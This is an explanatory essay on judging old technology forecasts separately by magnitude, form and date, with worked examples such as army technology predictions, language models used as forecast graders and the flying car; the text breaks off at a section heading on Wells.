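# Technology forecasts that were right about magnitude and wrong about form

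## What a technology forecast claims: magnitude, form and date

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines and methods will come into use, when they will arrive and how large their effects will be. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern practice to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey of wartime research that a committee under Theodore von Karman wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. The RAND Corporation, which began in the late 1940s partly to forecast technology for the Air Force, later developed the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again, for several rounds. Private companies began forecasting seriously in the 1960s and 1970s.

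The same report defines a technology forecast as a prediction about a useful machine, material, technique or process. The forecast may cover the technology's invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance or rate of diffusion (how fast people take it up). An encyclopedia entry by the Union of International Associations (UIA) lists "the timing, the character, and the extent of change", which roughly correspond to date, form and magnitude as used here.

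Magnitude is the size of a change in an outcome that the forecaster names in advance, such as trips taken, deaths or the share of tasks that machines do. Form is how the change comes about, including the device, the method, the actors and the sequence of events. People who ask whether an old forecast "came true" usually don't separate these parts, so their answer depends on which one they happen to look at.

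### One forecast, taken apart

Suppose a consultant predicted in 1985 that by 2005 half the households in Milltown, an invented town, would order their groceries from home, on a terminal that the cable company attached to the television. The outcome is the share of households that order groceries from home, and the magnitude is one half. The form includes a device (the terminal on the television) and an actor (the cable company). The date is 2005.

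A forecast can get any one of these wrong and the others right. Suppose half the households do order from home in 2005, but they use a personal computer and buy from a supermarket's website. The consultant was then right about the magnitude and the date but wrong about the form. If the cable terminals catch on as described but ten years late, only the date was wrong. If the terminals are installed on time and everyone who orders from home uses one, but that is only one household in fifty, the consultant was right about the device and the company but overestimated the magnitude by a factor of twenty-five.

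Date and magnitude are hard to separate. Suppose the share is a fifth in 2005 and reaches one half in 2015. A critic could correctly say either that the consultant was ten years early or that the consultant's figure for 2005 was far too high. Whoever scores the forecast has to choose between these descriptions before looking at the outcome, or they will tend to choose the one that gives the verdict they prefer. Making this choice is one purpose of a scoring rule, which is fixed beforehand and defines what counts as a hit, a partial hit or a miss.

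With the date set aside, magnitude and form combine in four ways.

| | Form right | Form wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Magnitude right** | Half of households order from home, on cable terminals. A full hit. | Half of households order from home, on supermarket websites. A form error. |
| **Magnitude wrong** | One household in fifty orders from home, on a cable terminal. | One household in fifty orders from home, by telephone. A plain miss. |

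A form error is a forecast that got the magnitude right and the form wrong. A forecast that described the wrong device and also misjudged the size of the change is not a form error.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly suspects that something like this will happen with many long-expected inventions, including nuclear fusion and flying cars. On the blog The Technium, Kelly writes that what arrives "is probably not what we imagine right now", though it will feel as if people had expected it. That feeling makes it harder to score forecasts accurately, because readers will tend to give the old forecaster credit for the new invention, including details that the forecaster got wrong.

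A forecast must also name its outcome in advance, for a similar reason. In the nineteenth century both the friends and the enemies of the railway expected it to kill off the horse. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, a short essay on the University of Minnesota's website, reports that the number of horses grew instead, and in Britain did not peak until 1905. Trains were fast and cheap, but people and goods still had to get to the station, and a growing economy had more and more to carry there. Someone who expected the railway to bring huge change was right about the volume of rail traffic but wrong about whether the number of horses would rise or fall. Unless the forecaster said which outcome they meant, a friendly reader can judge the forecast by rail traffic and a hostile one can judge it by the number of horses.

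A forecast can score well on magnitude and form and still miss what mattered most, because comparing its claims with events does not reveal what it left out. The technology analyst Evans (2017), in *Asking the wrong questions*, recalls a grandfather who foresaw a good part of modern computing but could not imagine, in the 1950s, why his own daughter wanted to work. Science fiction of that decade has interstellar liners whose passengers queue to buy paper tickets. Evans concludes that people facing fundamental change "make predictions about the wrong things".

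A retrospective is a study that scores old forecasts against what happened. A household does a small one when it compares January's budget with its bank statements in December.

### What a device is for

Much of the difficulty in scoring form arises because a forecaster can describe a technology by what it is or by what it does. A technology's function is what it does for its user, regardless of the device. A wristwatch and the clock on a phone are different devices with the same function, telling the time.

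Real forecasts tend to mix the two. *Invention and the Patent System* (Gilfillan, 1964), a study for the US Congress, lists basic inventions that patents and the other usual means of support were failing to bring along, including a voice-operated typewriter, a print-reading machine and a "home radio-printed newspaper". Gilfillan was arguing about how to fund such inventions, since a 17-year patent could run out before they earned anything, and gave no dates for them in that passage. The radio-printed newspaper is described fairly exactly as a device, a machine in the house that receives the news by radio and prints it on paper. Its function is to let people read the day's news at home without a delivery. A phone that shows the headlines at breakfast serves that function but is a different device, so whether Gilfillan's idea arrived depends on whether the scorer goes by the function or the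 device.

One device can also serve functions that nobody planned for it. *Taking apart the roads ahead*, an essay on the failed futures of information technology, draws on the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker to argue that a technology's design does not determine its social function, which users also help to shape. A forecaster who correctly describes a machine therefore still has to predict what people will do with it before saying how much effect it will have.

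Forecasting methods differ in whether they predict magnitude, form or date. A trend line such as Moore's law, which projects the past rate of improvement in computer processing, gives a quantity and a date but little information about the device. A Delphi panel can instead produce mainly a forecast of what will be invented, with a loose date. The National Research Council recounts that, in a study RAND reported in 1964, the organisers asked participants to list breakthroughs they considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years.

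### What will happen and what could happen

A forecaster predicts what will happen. A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, in more detail than a single prediction. For example, a couple planning an outdoor wedding look up the forecast, which gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. They also talk through a scenario in which it pours at two o'clock, the caterer's van gets stuck in the field and eighty guests have to fit into the barn. They don't expect all of this to happen, but they want to find out whether the barn is big enough.

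Herman Kahn pioneered scenarios as a formal method at RAND, early in the Cold War, to think through nuclear deterrence. He often started from a future without surprises and worked outward, knowing that such a future was itself unlikely. Practitioners usually write scenarios in sets. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of the techniques, explains that the future is uncertain, so people have to prepare for several plausible versions of it, not only the one they expect.

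In practice, people use the word "scenario" more loosely. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenario studies by whether their users want to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. For the last of these, planners often use backcasting, starting from a future state and working back to the present to find the steps that would lead there. The paper counts predictions as scenarios because many practitioners do, though it acknowledges that Kahn would not have.

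Climate scientists distinguish forecasts from scenarios more sharply, and their version is more useful here. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate change, says that forecasts indicate the outcomes their makers consider most likely, while scenarios are alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods". The IPCC's Working Group II had earlier written that a projection becomes a forecast once somebody labels it "most likely". On this view, the same ten pages about the year 2030 could be a scenario or a forecast, depending on whether the writer presents them as one possibility among several or as what will probably happen.

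Writing about AI includes both scenarios and forecasts. The UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios in July 2026, which Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes as a way to explore plausible futures and make policy more robust. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups them by magnitude, according to whether progress in AI capabilities has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. Security, adoption, jobs and cooperation between countries are further uncertainties, and these cover much of the form. By contrast, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues offer one storyline with two endings in *AI 2027* (2025). They call it their "best guess" and say their goal is predictive accuracy, so their scenario is also a forecast.

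Readers can fairly score a forecast against events, but it is less clear what it would mean to score a scenario that nobody called likely. They can still ask whether a set of scenarios included anything close to what happened, and whether the people who used it were better prepared, but they can't call the author wrong on the basis of one scenario from the set.

### Harm, and the ways to it

When a forecast concerns a danger, planners usually want a threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where somebody could stop it. The term comes from computer security. The *threat modeling* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a kind of risk assessment that models both attack and defence for something like an application, a computer or a body of data. AI regulators have borrowed the idea. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*,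 part of a voluntary code for companies that have to comply with the EU's AI Act, asks developers of the most advanced models to specify the "pathways" by which a serious risk could arise. The chapter calls this "risk modelling" because security engineers already use "threat modelling" in a sense of their own.

A pathway is one sequence of steps leading to an outcome that other sequences could also reach. For example, a family could lose its jewellery because a burglar watches the house until everyone has left for work, forces the back window and empties the bedroom drawer. Other pathways to the same loss include a fire and theft by a cleaner with a key.

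A lock on the back window is a pathway-specific safeguard, which works only if the harm comes by the pathway it was designed for. Moving the jewellery to a bank vault is a general safeguard, which reduces the loss across many pathways, including some the family never thought of, such as a burst pipe. General safeguards have drawbacks too, since the family can't wear jewellery while it is in a vault. A family that is sure of the form the harm will take, in this case a burglary through the back window, may reasonably just buy the lock.

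### Which part has to be right

According to the National Research Council, a forecast succeeds if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. On this account, accuracy is desirable but not strictly necessary. *Technology forecasting*, an overview from the engineering body IEEE, mentions decisions about where to put research money, which standards to adopt, how to arrange supply chains and how to fit regulation to coming technology. These decisions do not all depend on the same part of a forecast.

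An investor needs to know the form, down to the name of the company. Xerox did pioneering work on the graphical interface, with its windows and mouse, but profited from it less than it might have. IBM lost the personal computer market. AT&T, despite its early dominance, never controlled mobile phones or the internet. An investor who foresaw the rise of personal computing and backed Xerox because of its interface would have been right about the magnitude but gained little. The date matters too, because an investor can run out of money before the forecast comes true.

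Regulators have a different difficulty, because a rule has to refer to something an official can measure. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. This threshold is a proxy for being "among the most capable models in the world". The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter for the European Commission assumed that the obligations would fall on about 5 to 15 companies. They warned on publication that the threshold might soon stop identifying the most advanced models, since estimates put the number of models above it in the hundreds within a few years. Their suggested remedies included raising the threshold or adding tests of what a model can do. Legislators can be right that AI will advance quickly and still write a rule that catches the wrong models, because the rule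 depends on a particular relation between computing power and danger.

For an emergency planner, magnitude often matters most. An official might have to prepare for a night when 3,000 people can't go home. Camp beds, blankets and drinking water will be useful whether the cause is a flood, a fire or a chemical spill, so an official who expected a flood and got a fire has wasted little of the money spent on them. Any sandbags, however, would be useless in the fire, because they protect only against floods. The date hardly affects the decision to keep supplies, though it does affect how often someone has to replace the water.

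So a form error can ruin one person's plan and barely disturb another's. How much this should worry anyone depends first on how often forecasters who were right that a large change was coming were wrong about its form. It also depends on what such errors imply for plans that rest on one AI scenario, with its particular systems, companies and order of events. A ministry with such a plan might be correct about how much AI will change and still have spent most of its money preparing for the wrong kind of change.

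## How to score magnitude and form separately

Scoring an old forecast requires turning it into questions with definite answers. For a prediction like the Milltown consultant's, about ordering groceries from home on cable terminals, this takes seven steps. The order matters because a scorer who already knows the outcome can bias almost any of them, often without noticing.

### From a sentence to a scoring rule

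The first step is to copy the forecaster's exact words, because scorers often work from reworded versions. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scored predictions from the 1990s about army equipment in 2020. It changed forecasts that a technology might become available if research went well into statements that it would be available. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead excluded forecasts worded with "may" or "could" and treated "likely" and "probably" as "will". A cautious forecaster would get a different record under each policy, and readers can see why only if they can check the original wording.

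The scorer then names the outcome and the threshold. For Milltown, the threshold is half of all households, though someone still has to decide whether a single order from home is enough for a household to count. The outcome should not mention the device. If the scorer counts only orders from cable terminals, a town where half the households use supermarket websites scores zero, and the score can't distinguish a forecast that was wrong only about form from one that was also wrong about magnitude.

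Many disputes about old forecasts are about what threshold the forecast had to meet. In 1949 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb Research, which scored the predictions of Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, marked this incorrect. A reader objected in the comments on Karnofsky (2022), *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, an essay about the results. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, so Heinlein was right if one traveller is enough, but wrong if "space travel" means that ordinary people can book a seat.

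Mullins scores existence separately from adoption. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because somebody had built one by then, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not. The first forecast makes a claim about form, and the second adds a claim about magnitude.

Forecasts about AI vary just as much in how easy they are to check. *2025 in AI predictions* gives a plain "False" to the forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. It gives "Mostly false" to Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human", and notes that AI's uneven abilities make this difficult to evaluate.

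The scorer next lists the claims about form, one to a line. The consultant made two, one about the device and one about the company. If the telephone company had installed the terminals, the consultant would get one out of two. Mullins likewise split forecasts that joined two claims. Without a list, one striking detail that came true can lead a scorer to overlook the ones that didn't. The form score should stay in its own column and not be averaged with the magnitude score. An average of one half could mean that the consultant got the number of households right and the device wrong, or the reverse, and a cable company would want to know which.

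For the date, Mullins allowed an error of 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side. If a forecaster in 1990 predicted an event for 2000, the forecast counted as a success if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The consultant was looking twenty years ahead, so the window would run from 1999 to 2011. If the share of households did not reach one half until 2015, the forecast would fail. For a thirty-year forecast, the window covers nineteen calendar years. Widening the window for longer forecasts allows for the difficulty of dating distant events, but it also makes the test easier for people who look far ahead.

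Scorers also need a rule for vague dates. Mullins's team wrote a dictionary in which "soon" means one to five years and "not too distant future" means six to ten, while "in the future" is too vague to include. The definitions are arbitrary, but they apply equally to every forecaster.

The scorer also has to decide what earns partial credit. Mullins gives the example of a forecast that solar cells would reach 40 per cent efficiency by 2005, when the true figure was 36 per cent. The team would record this as partly realised and count it separately from the successes. How a scorer treats such cases can change a success rate considerably. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48 per cent if only full hits count, 57 per cent if a partial hit earns half credit, and 67 per cent if partial hits count in full.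 One partial hit was a forecast about opposition to data centres in the United States. The report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that data centres did become a campaign issue, but the forecast had also included an effect on the 2026 election results.

Several people should work through these steps separately and then compare their readings. If the readings differ, the forecaster was probably vague, and it is better to discover this before anyone knows which reading would count as a hit. Mullins's analysts rated how much interpretation each forecast needed, and 41 per cent of the 435 they could verify needed a moderate amount or a lot.

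Scorers should look up what happened only after the rule is written, and each should then give a score without seeing the others'. In practice, they already know a good deal, such as that smartphones exist, but they can at least wait to collect the figures until they have written the rule, and ask someone else to collect them. Looking up the outcome may also show that they misread the forecast. In 1964 a RAND panel predicted that by 1984 the military would use a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka seems to fit that description but dates from 1942, so Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the panel.

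### Eighty-one predictions about the army of 2020

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, took predictions from five sources, including a magazine article, a think tank's report and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. They excluded statements that were too vague, such as "growing role of information", and any they could not check from public sources, which left 81. Ten senior Army scientists assessed these independently, each covering only the subjects they knew, and produced 637 assessments.

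Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, somebody in any technologically developed country had built a complete system that passed its tests, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. They chose not to ask how widely armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on whether a war breaks out. That choice is sensible for a laboratory deciding what to research, but it means their scores mostly measure form rather than magnitude. One working robot scout counts as much as ten thousand, so a general could not tell from a high score how different the battlefield would be.

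The assessors could give partial credit, on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). Kott and Perconti justify this with the example of a forecast that some technology will perform functions Y and Z. Thirty years later it performs Y, but nobody has built Z because armies no longer want it. They think such a forecast deserves some credit. Scoring Y and Z on separate lines would give the same credit and also record which half came true.

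Of the eight assessors who judged whether a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six gave a 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0. When scores differed like this, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view rather than an average, giving special weight to the assessors who knew the field best and to clear published evidence. This stops one poorly informed guess from lowering a score, but it also gives the final decision to the people who designed the study.

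They then calculated the accuracy of the whole set in three ways.

| Scoring rule | What earns credit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Each forecast counts for its score, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 |
| At least half true | 66 of 81 forecasts | 0.81 |
| Promising direction | 72 of 81 forecasts, whether or not the system exists yet | 0.89 |

The result would have fallen from 0.81 to 0.73 if the rule had required forecasts to be more than "half true". Only 59 forecasts scored above one half, and seven scored exactly one half. A forecast's subject made a larger difference. Forecasts about sensors, networks and other information technology averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Kott and Perconti found the reasons for this gap "far from obvious".

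The 0.89 figure is the least convincing because a forecast could earn credit for being about a field where research had advanced and was still active. One writer predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. Two others predicted that a laser on a combat aircraft could destroy another aircraft. These predictions can't both be entirely true, but a scorer who asks only whether their shared field is still promising has no obvious way to distinguish them.

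The three figures omit technologies that arrived without anyone in the set predicting them. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the vague wording, because a country that fails to foresee an important weapon may first encounter it when an enemy has it.

### How general a description can be

Any miss becomes a hit if the scorer describes the change generally enough. The Milltown consultant predicted cable terminals, but households used personal computers. The consultant was right if the scorer records the prediction as "a screen in the home". If the scorer records it as "new technology will change how people shop", it would also have been right in 1885, because of mail-order catalogues. A hostile scorer can also turn a hit into a miss by requiring the forecast to match minor details, such as the terminal's colour.

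There is no natural level of description at which to score a forecast. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score, yet called Naisbitt's big-picture accuracy mixed. Scorers also disagree about the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Luu describes Kurzweil's predictions as generally wrong in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, while Karnofsky, according to *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, rated them between "fine" and "mediocre".

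A scorer can choose the level of description according to the decision the forecast is meant to serve. A cable company deciding in 1985 whether to buy 4,000 terminals needs the forecast to get the device right, so for the company it was a miss. A supermarket owner deciding whether to enlarge the car park mainly needs to know how many customers will stop driving in. The forecast was a hit for the owner, because it doesn't matter to that decision whether customers order through a website or a cable terminal. Both verdicts are fair if the scorer says which decision each applies to.

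*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* applies this reasoning to an essay about AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner. One of Aschenbrenner's claims holds if it means only that the very best models remain proprietary. The scorer graded a broader reading because the essay's policy conclusions depended on it, including the conclusion that model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, should be treated as state secrets. The scorer stated this reason and invited readers to dispute it. Still, a scorer can choose the decision that produces the verdict they want, so they should name the decision before looking at the outcome. If the forecaster named a decision, that one is usually best.

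Scorers can also test the rule itself by matching forecasts to the wrong outcomes. Suppose a scorer has forecasts of home shopping for twenty towns, and fifteen earn credit. The scorer shuffles the outcomes, so that the forecast for Milltown is compared with the record of another town, and applies the same rule again. If only four forecasts now earn credit, the scorer can use the rule to distinguish accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones. If thirteen do, most of the original fifteen hits were easy to get.

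The wrong outcomes must concern the same subject as the forecast but differ from the true outcome. A prediction about tanks will fail against a fact about radar even under a lax rule, which makes the rule look strict. If home shopping grew at the same pace in all twenty towns, shuffling the forecasts among them will barely lower the scores, even if the forecasters were right about the general trend. The scorer can then use outcomes from another year. The year the forecast was written is especially useful, because a forecast that already fit the world then did not predict any change. For example, RAND's rocket weapon, if it really was a bazooka, would already have earned credit against the world of 1964.

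Mullins did a similar test for dates by calculating how often a random guess would succeed. The test covered forecasts of up to 36 years and errors of up to 23 years, so Mullins assumed that an event was equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. If a forecast looks *t* years ahead and the rule allows an error of a fraction *x* of that time on either side, the window is 1 + 2*tx* years wide. For a ten-year forecast with a 30 per cent allowance, the window is seven years, so a random guess has a 7/59, or about 12 per cent, chance of success. Averaged over forecasts of every length from 1 to 36 years, the chance is 21 per cent. With an allowance of 100 per cent, it rises to 60 per cent. The 59-year assumption is crude, but it provides a baseline for the 35 per cent of forecasts that succeeded in Mullins's set.

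Even under a strict rule, forecasters can score well by predicting the obvious. Arb's scorers therefore rated each prediction's difficulty separately. Cold Takes, Karnofsky's blog, describes this rating as their guess at how far the prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. These ratings are useful, but they rely on people today judging what seemed obvious decades ago.

### "Almost right"

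Forecasters are poor judges of their own misses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from nearly 300 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes how they defended the ones that failed. Many argued they had been almost right. For example, experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Others said they had been wrong only about the timing.

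Such defences are sometimes true, and the coup might well have succeeded. But the experts used them selectively, since those whose predictions had come true seldom concluded that they had almost been wrong. A scoring rule makes the same allowances for every forecaster, with a window around the predicted date and partial credit for near misses.

A forecaster who claims to have been "right about the big picture and wrong about the details" may be describing a form error or making an excuse. The claim describes a form error if the forecaster named a measurable outcome and the measurement came out as predicted. The Milltown consultant passes this test because the forecast included the figure of one half. A consultant who had predicted only "a revolution in shopping" would fail it, because that phrase names no measurable outcome.

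Scorers are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had expected it. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the chances they had given to results they believed had happened. Similarly, a scorer who owns a smartphone may read Gilfillan's "home radio-printed newspaper" as a prediction of one.

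### Scoring with language models

By late 2025, language models had made scoring cheap. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, collected a month of discussions from December 2015 on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. GPT-5.1 summarised what had happened since and graded the commenters. The job took 930 queries and about an hour, and it cost about $58.

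Karpathy asked the model to use the "benefit of hindsight" and pick out the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, but he did not define what would earn an A. In his *Hall of Fame* of top commenters, for example, one A+ is for being "clear-eyed about Go's runtime complexity" (Go is a programming language). That opinion may have been sound, but it includes no outcome or date, so it is hard to see what could have proved it wrong. The method is good for finding old comments worth reading, but the grades don't measure forecasting accuracy.

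A model can also apply a rule that people have already used. Arb's project took around eight person-weeks, and Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tried to automate part of it. Spicer used OpenAI's models to extract predictions from a newspaper article by Asimov and score them by Arb's system, which gives two points for a clear hit, one for an ambiguous case or near miss, and none for a clear miss. Ten of the predictions matched ones that Arb had scored, and seven of those got the same score. The models generally gave lower scores than Arb. Ten predictions are very few, though, and Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, which partly explains the agreement.

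Models were less reliable at deciding what counted as a prediction. Spicer found that GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 predictions from the same article on different runs, while the later model o1 extracted 12 to 17. Missing half the predictions can change the success rate as much as scoring them badly. Scorers can avoid this by setting the list of forecasts themselves.

Models score forecasts much better when the criteria are set beforehand. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025, each with precise conditions for a yes or a no. In January 2026, AI agents looked up the answers. A human expert checked 100 of them and found four errors. The expert took 13 minutes per question on average, so checking the whole set by hand would have taken about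 325 hours. Forecasters now routinely delegate this kind of work. In August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* scored ten predictions about AI with a lot of help from two models, Fable and Sol.

Old forecasts are harder to score than the questions Bosse and colleagues used, which ran for only a few months and had no vague wording to interpret. Even so, in two of the four errors, the system answered a question it should have annulled because the necessary data was unavailable. Agents running on Gemini 3 Pro did most of the work, and on their own they would not have annulled any questions. They tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the question's rules allowed that source. For forecasts from 1964, "nobody can tell" will often be the correct answer. A scorer who uses a model should explicitly offer it that option and check by hand some of the cases where it gave a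 definite score.

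## Flying cars and four other forecasts, scored

The flying car is the usual example of a failed technology forecast. Judged by the numbers that forecasters published at the time, the forecast was a plain miss. Some people say it was right in spirit, because phones and delivery drones now do much of what people wanted a flying car for. That would make it a form error.

### A plane in every garage

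Henry Ford made the best-known flying car forecast in 1940. Mental Floss' *Henry Ford's Attempt to Make Us All Pilots* quotes him as saying, "Mark my words: a combination airplane and motorcar is coming." He gave no quantity or date, so nobody can score the forecast's magnitude. Ford had already tried to build a plane for the masses, the Flivver of 1926. According to Smithsonian Magazine, that dream ended in February 1928, when a crash killed the Flivver's only test pilot.

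Other forecasters gave figures. Around 1930 the market researcher Charles Coolidge Parlin, who had earlier foreseen the mergers and failures among carmakers, spent six months surveying aviation. Time reported that he "conservatively" predicted 250,000 privately owned planes within ten years and a million within fifteen. In 1945 the US Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA) forecast 400,000 registered aircraft by 1955, including 320,000 for personal and business use, according to General Aviation News (2013). American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage* (2025) instead gives the CAA's forecast as a range, from 400,000 to two million personal planes, and reports that the *Saturday Evening Post* expected between three and fifteen million. The American Historical Association's pamphlet *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?* (1945) found predictions as low as 20,000 and admitted that all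 such predictions were guesses.

The CAA's forecast of 400,000 aircraft by 1955 is a good one to score because it has a number and a date and was modest for its time.

The forecasters were also fairly clear about function and form. Families would use their aircraft to commute, shop, visit friends and go on holiday. They would own the machine, fly it themselves and keep it at home. In February 1951 the cover of *Popular Mechanics* showed a man in a hat and overcoat pushing a small yellow helicopter into a suburban garage. The magazine told readers that almost anyone could learn to fly one in two hours.

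For about a year the CAA's forecast seemed right. Americans bought 33,254 personal planes in 1946, five times as many as in any earlier year, and Macy's in New York stocked one. Ten years of sales at that rate would have added about 330,000 planes, close to the CAA's 320,000. But sales fell by half in 1947 and by half again in 1948. Socks and household appliances kept selling well, so a general slump does not explain the fall.

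In January 2024 the US registry held about 287,696 general aviation aircraft, according to the *General Aviation and Part 135 Activity Survey*. General aviation is most civil flying other than the airlines, so the count includes company jets and crop dusters as well as family planes. The total was still 28 per cent below the CAA's forecast nearly seventy years after the target date, even though the country's population had roughly doubled.

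Cost was one obstacle. The 1945 pamphlet estimated that buying a $2,000 plane and flying it 100 hours a year would cost at least $9,000 over seven years, enough to buy and run three or four good cars in succession. In machines that could both drive and fly, the equipment for each job also got in the way of the other. In 1936 the government took delivery of an autogyro, a forerunner of the helicopter, that could travel by road. It cruised there at 25 miles an hour, half the speed a Ford sedan could easily maintain.

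### Air taxis and drones in late 2026

Several companies now make electric air taxis, which take off vertically and carry a few passengers. Two American developers, Joby and Archer, once planned to start commercial flights in 2025. AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reports that both now aim for 2027. Four months before that, Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End* gave an earlier date for Joby. Archer's pilots have not yet taken its aircraft from a hover into forward flight on its wings, which Joby's pilots did with theirs in April 2025.

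Chinese operators are further along. EHang's pilotless air taxi has made nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries, according to Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026). 闫's *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 of its passenger flights took place in Hefei. But these flights don't yet replace ordinary trips. In August the local news outlet 大皖新闻 found, in *活力中国调研行* (2026), that the Hefei operator was flying invited customers and journalists on sightseeing loops that ended where they began. The public could not buy tickets, and commuter routes were still at the planning stage. *EHang steigert Auslieferungen deutlich* reports that the company delivered 36 aircraft in one quarter, a rate at which it would need more than 2,700 years to deliver 400,000.

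Even if air taxis succeed, they will differ from the forecast in form, since passengers will hire them and won't fly them.

Delivery drones have spread much faster. The American company Zipline made more than a million deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth in 2026, according to Dina's *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites* (2026). Wing, owned by Google's parent company, has also passed a million commercial deliveries, and Amazon's drones carried hundreds of thousands of parcels in the first part of the year, according to 陆's *配送越快完单率越高，亚马逊Prime Air宣布扩张六倍* (2026). In China, the delivery company Meituan had completed over a million drone orders by the end of June, according to IT之家's *美团无人机低空物流配送服务累计完成订单超 100 万单* (2026).

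### Whether the change came by other means

Judged by function, the flying car forecast was arguably a form error. A family in 1945 wanted a plane to reach distant shops and relatives. Today a drone can deliver the shopping, and Zipline's median order in October 2026 arrived 19 minutes after checkout. About nine in ten American adults own a smartphone, on which they can video-call a relative on another continent. On this reading, people's access to goods and to each other changed as much as the forecasters expected, but through different devices.

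Several writers reject this. Peter Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, summed up the complaint in 2011 as "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", referring to Twitter's limit on the length of a post. In an essay the same year, Thiel argued that travel had been getting faster for centuries until the supersonic Concorde retired in 2003. The engineer J. Storrs Hall notes in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that Americans' energy use per person stopped rising in the 1970s, and finds that the old predictions that failed were mostly those that needed a lot of energy. Hall thinks flying cars were technically possible and largely blames regulation and a cultural turn against energy use. The anthropologist David Graeber argued in 2012 that research had moved away from machines that might transform how people live and towards technologies of control and simulation.

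The economist Robert Gordon makes the most quantitative case for a slowdown, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He uses total factor productivity, which rises when output grows by more than extra labour and capital account for. In the United States it grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970, but by only about 0.6 per cent from 1970 to 1994. Growth picked up for a decade as computers and the internet spread, then slowed again. The economist John Kay made a similar argument in the 1990s, noting that people crossed the Atlantic by liner in 1939 and by jet in 1969, and that by 1999 the jet was no faster, though the seats were more comfortable.

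These writers use different outcomes, and a reader could accept Gordon's productivity figures while rejecting Graeber's explanation. Scoring the flying car requires an outcome close to what the forecast was about, and the three candidates lead to two different verdicts.

| Outcome variable | What happened | Verdict on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft, as the CAA forecast | 400,000 expected by 1955, about 288,000 in 2024 | Magnitude wrong, form wrong |
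| Speed of everyday travel | Little improvement since the motorway and the jet | Magnitude wrong, form wrong |
| Time needed to get goods or to see and talk to someone far away | Minutes by drone in some places, seconds by phone | Magnitude right, form wrong |

The stagnation reading depends on one of the first two outcomes, aircraft ownership or faster travel. Commuting is a reasonable test of speed, since the forecasters expected workers to fly home to the countryside each evening. The US Census Bureau put the average journey to work at 21.7 minutes in 1980 and 27.6 minutes in 2019. Some of the increase may come from people living further from work, but a change as large as the flying car should still have been visible.

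The more generous reading needs the third outcome, "access to goods and people", which the forecasters did not name. They counted aircraft. A scorer who switches to that outcome after seeing a smartphone is choosing the one that rescues the forecast. Counting drones in the same way can make the forecast look even better. China had 3.29 million registered drones at the end of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *英媒赞叹中国无人机送货* (2026). That falls within the *Saturday Evening Post*'s range of three to fifteen million, but only if the scorer ignores the difference in country and the fact that the *Post* was writing about aircraft that carry people.

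Thiel and the others are right about this forecast, but one failed forecast doesn't prove they are right about technology in general. It might only show that personal aircraft were a poor idea, and even Kay concedes that people in the 1960s underestimated progress in electronics.

### Wells's atomic bombs

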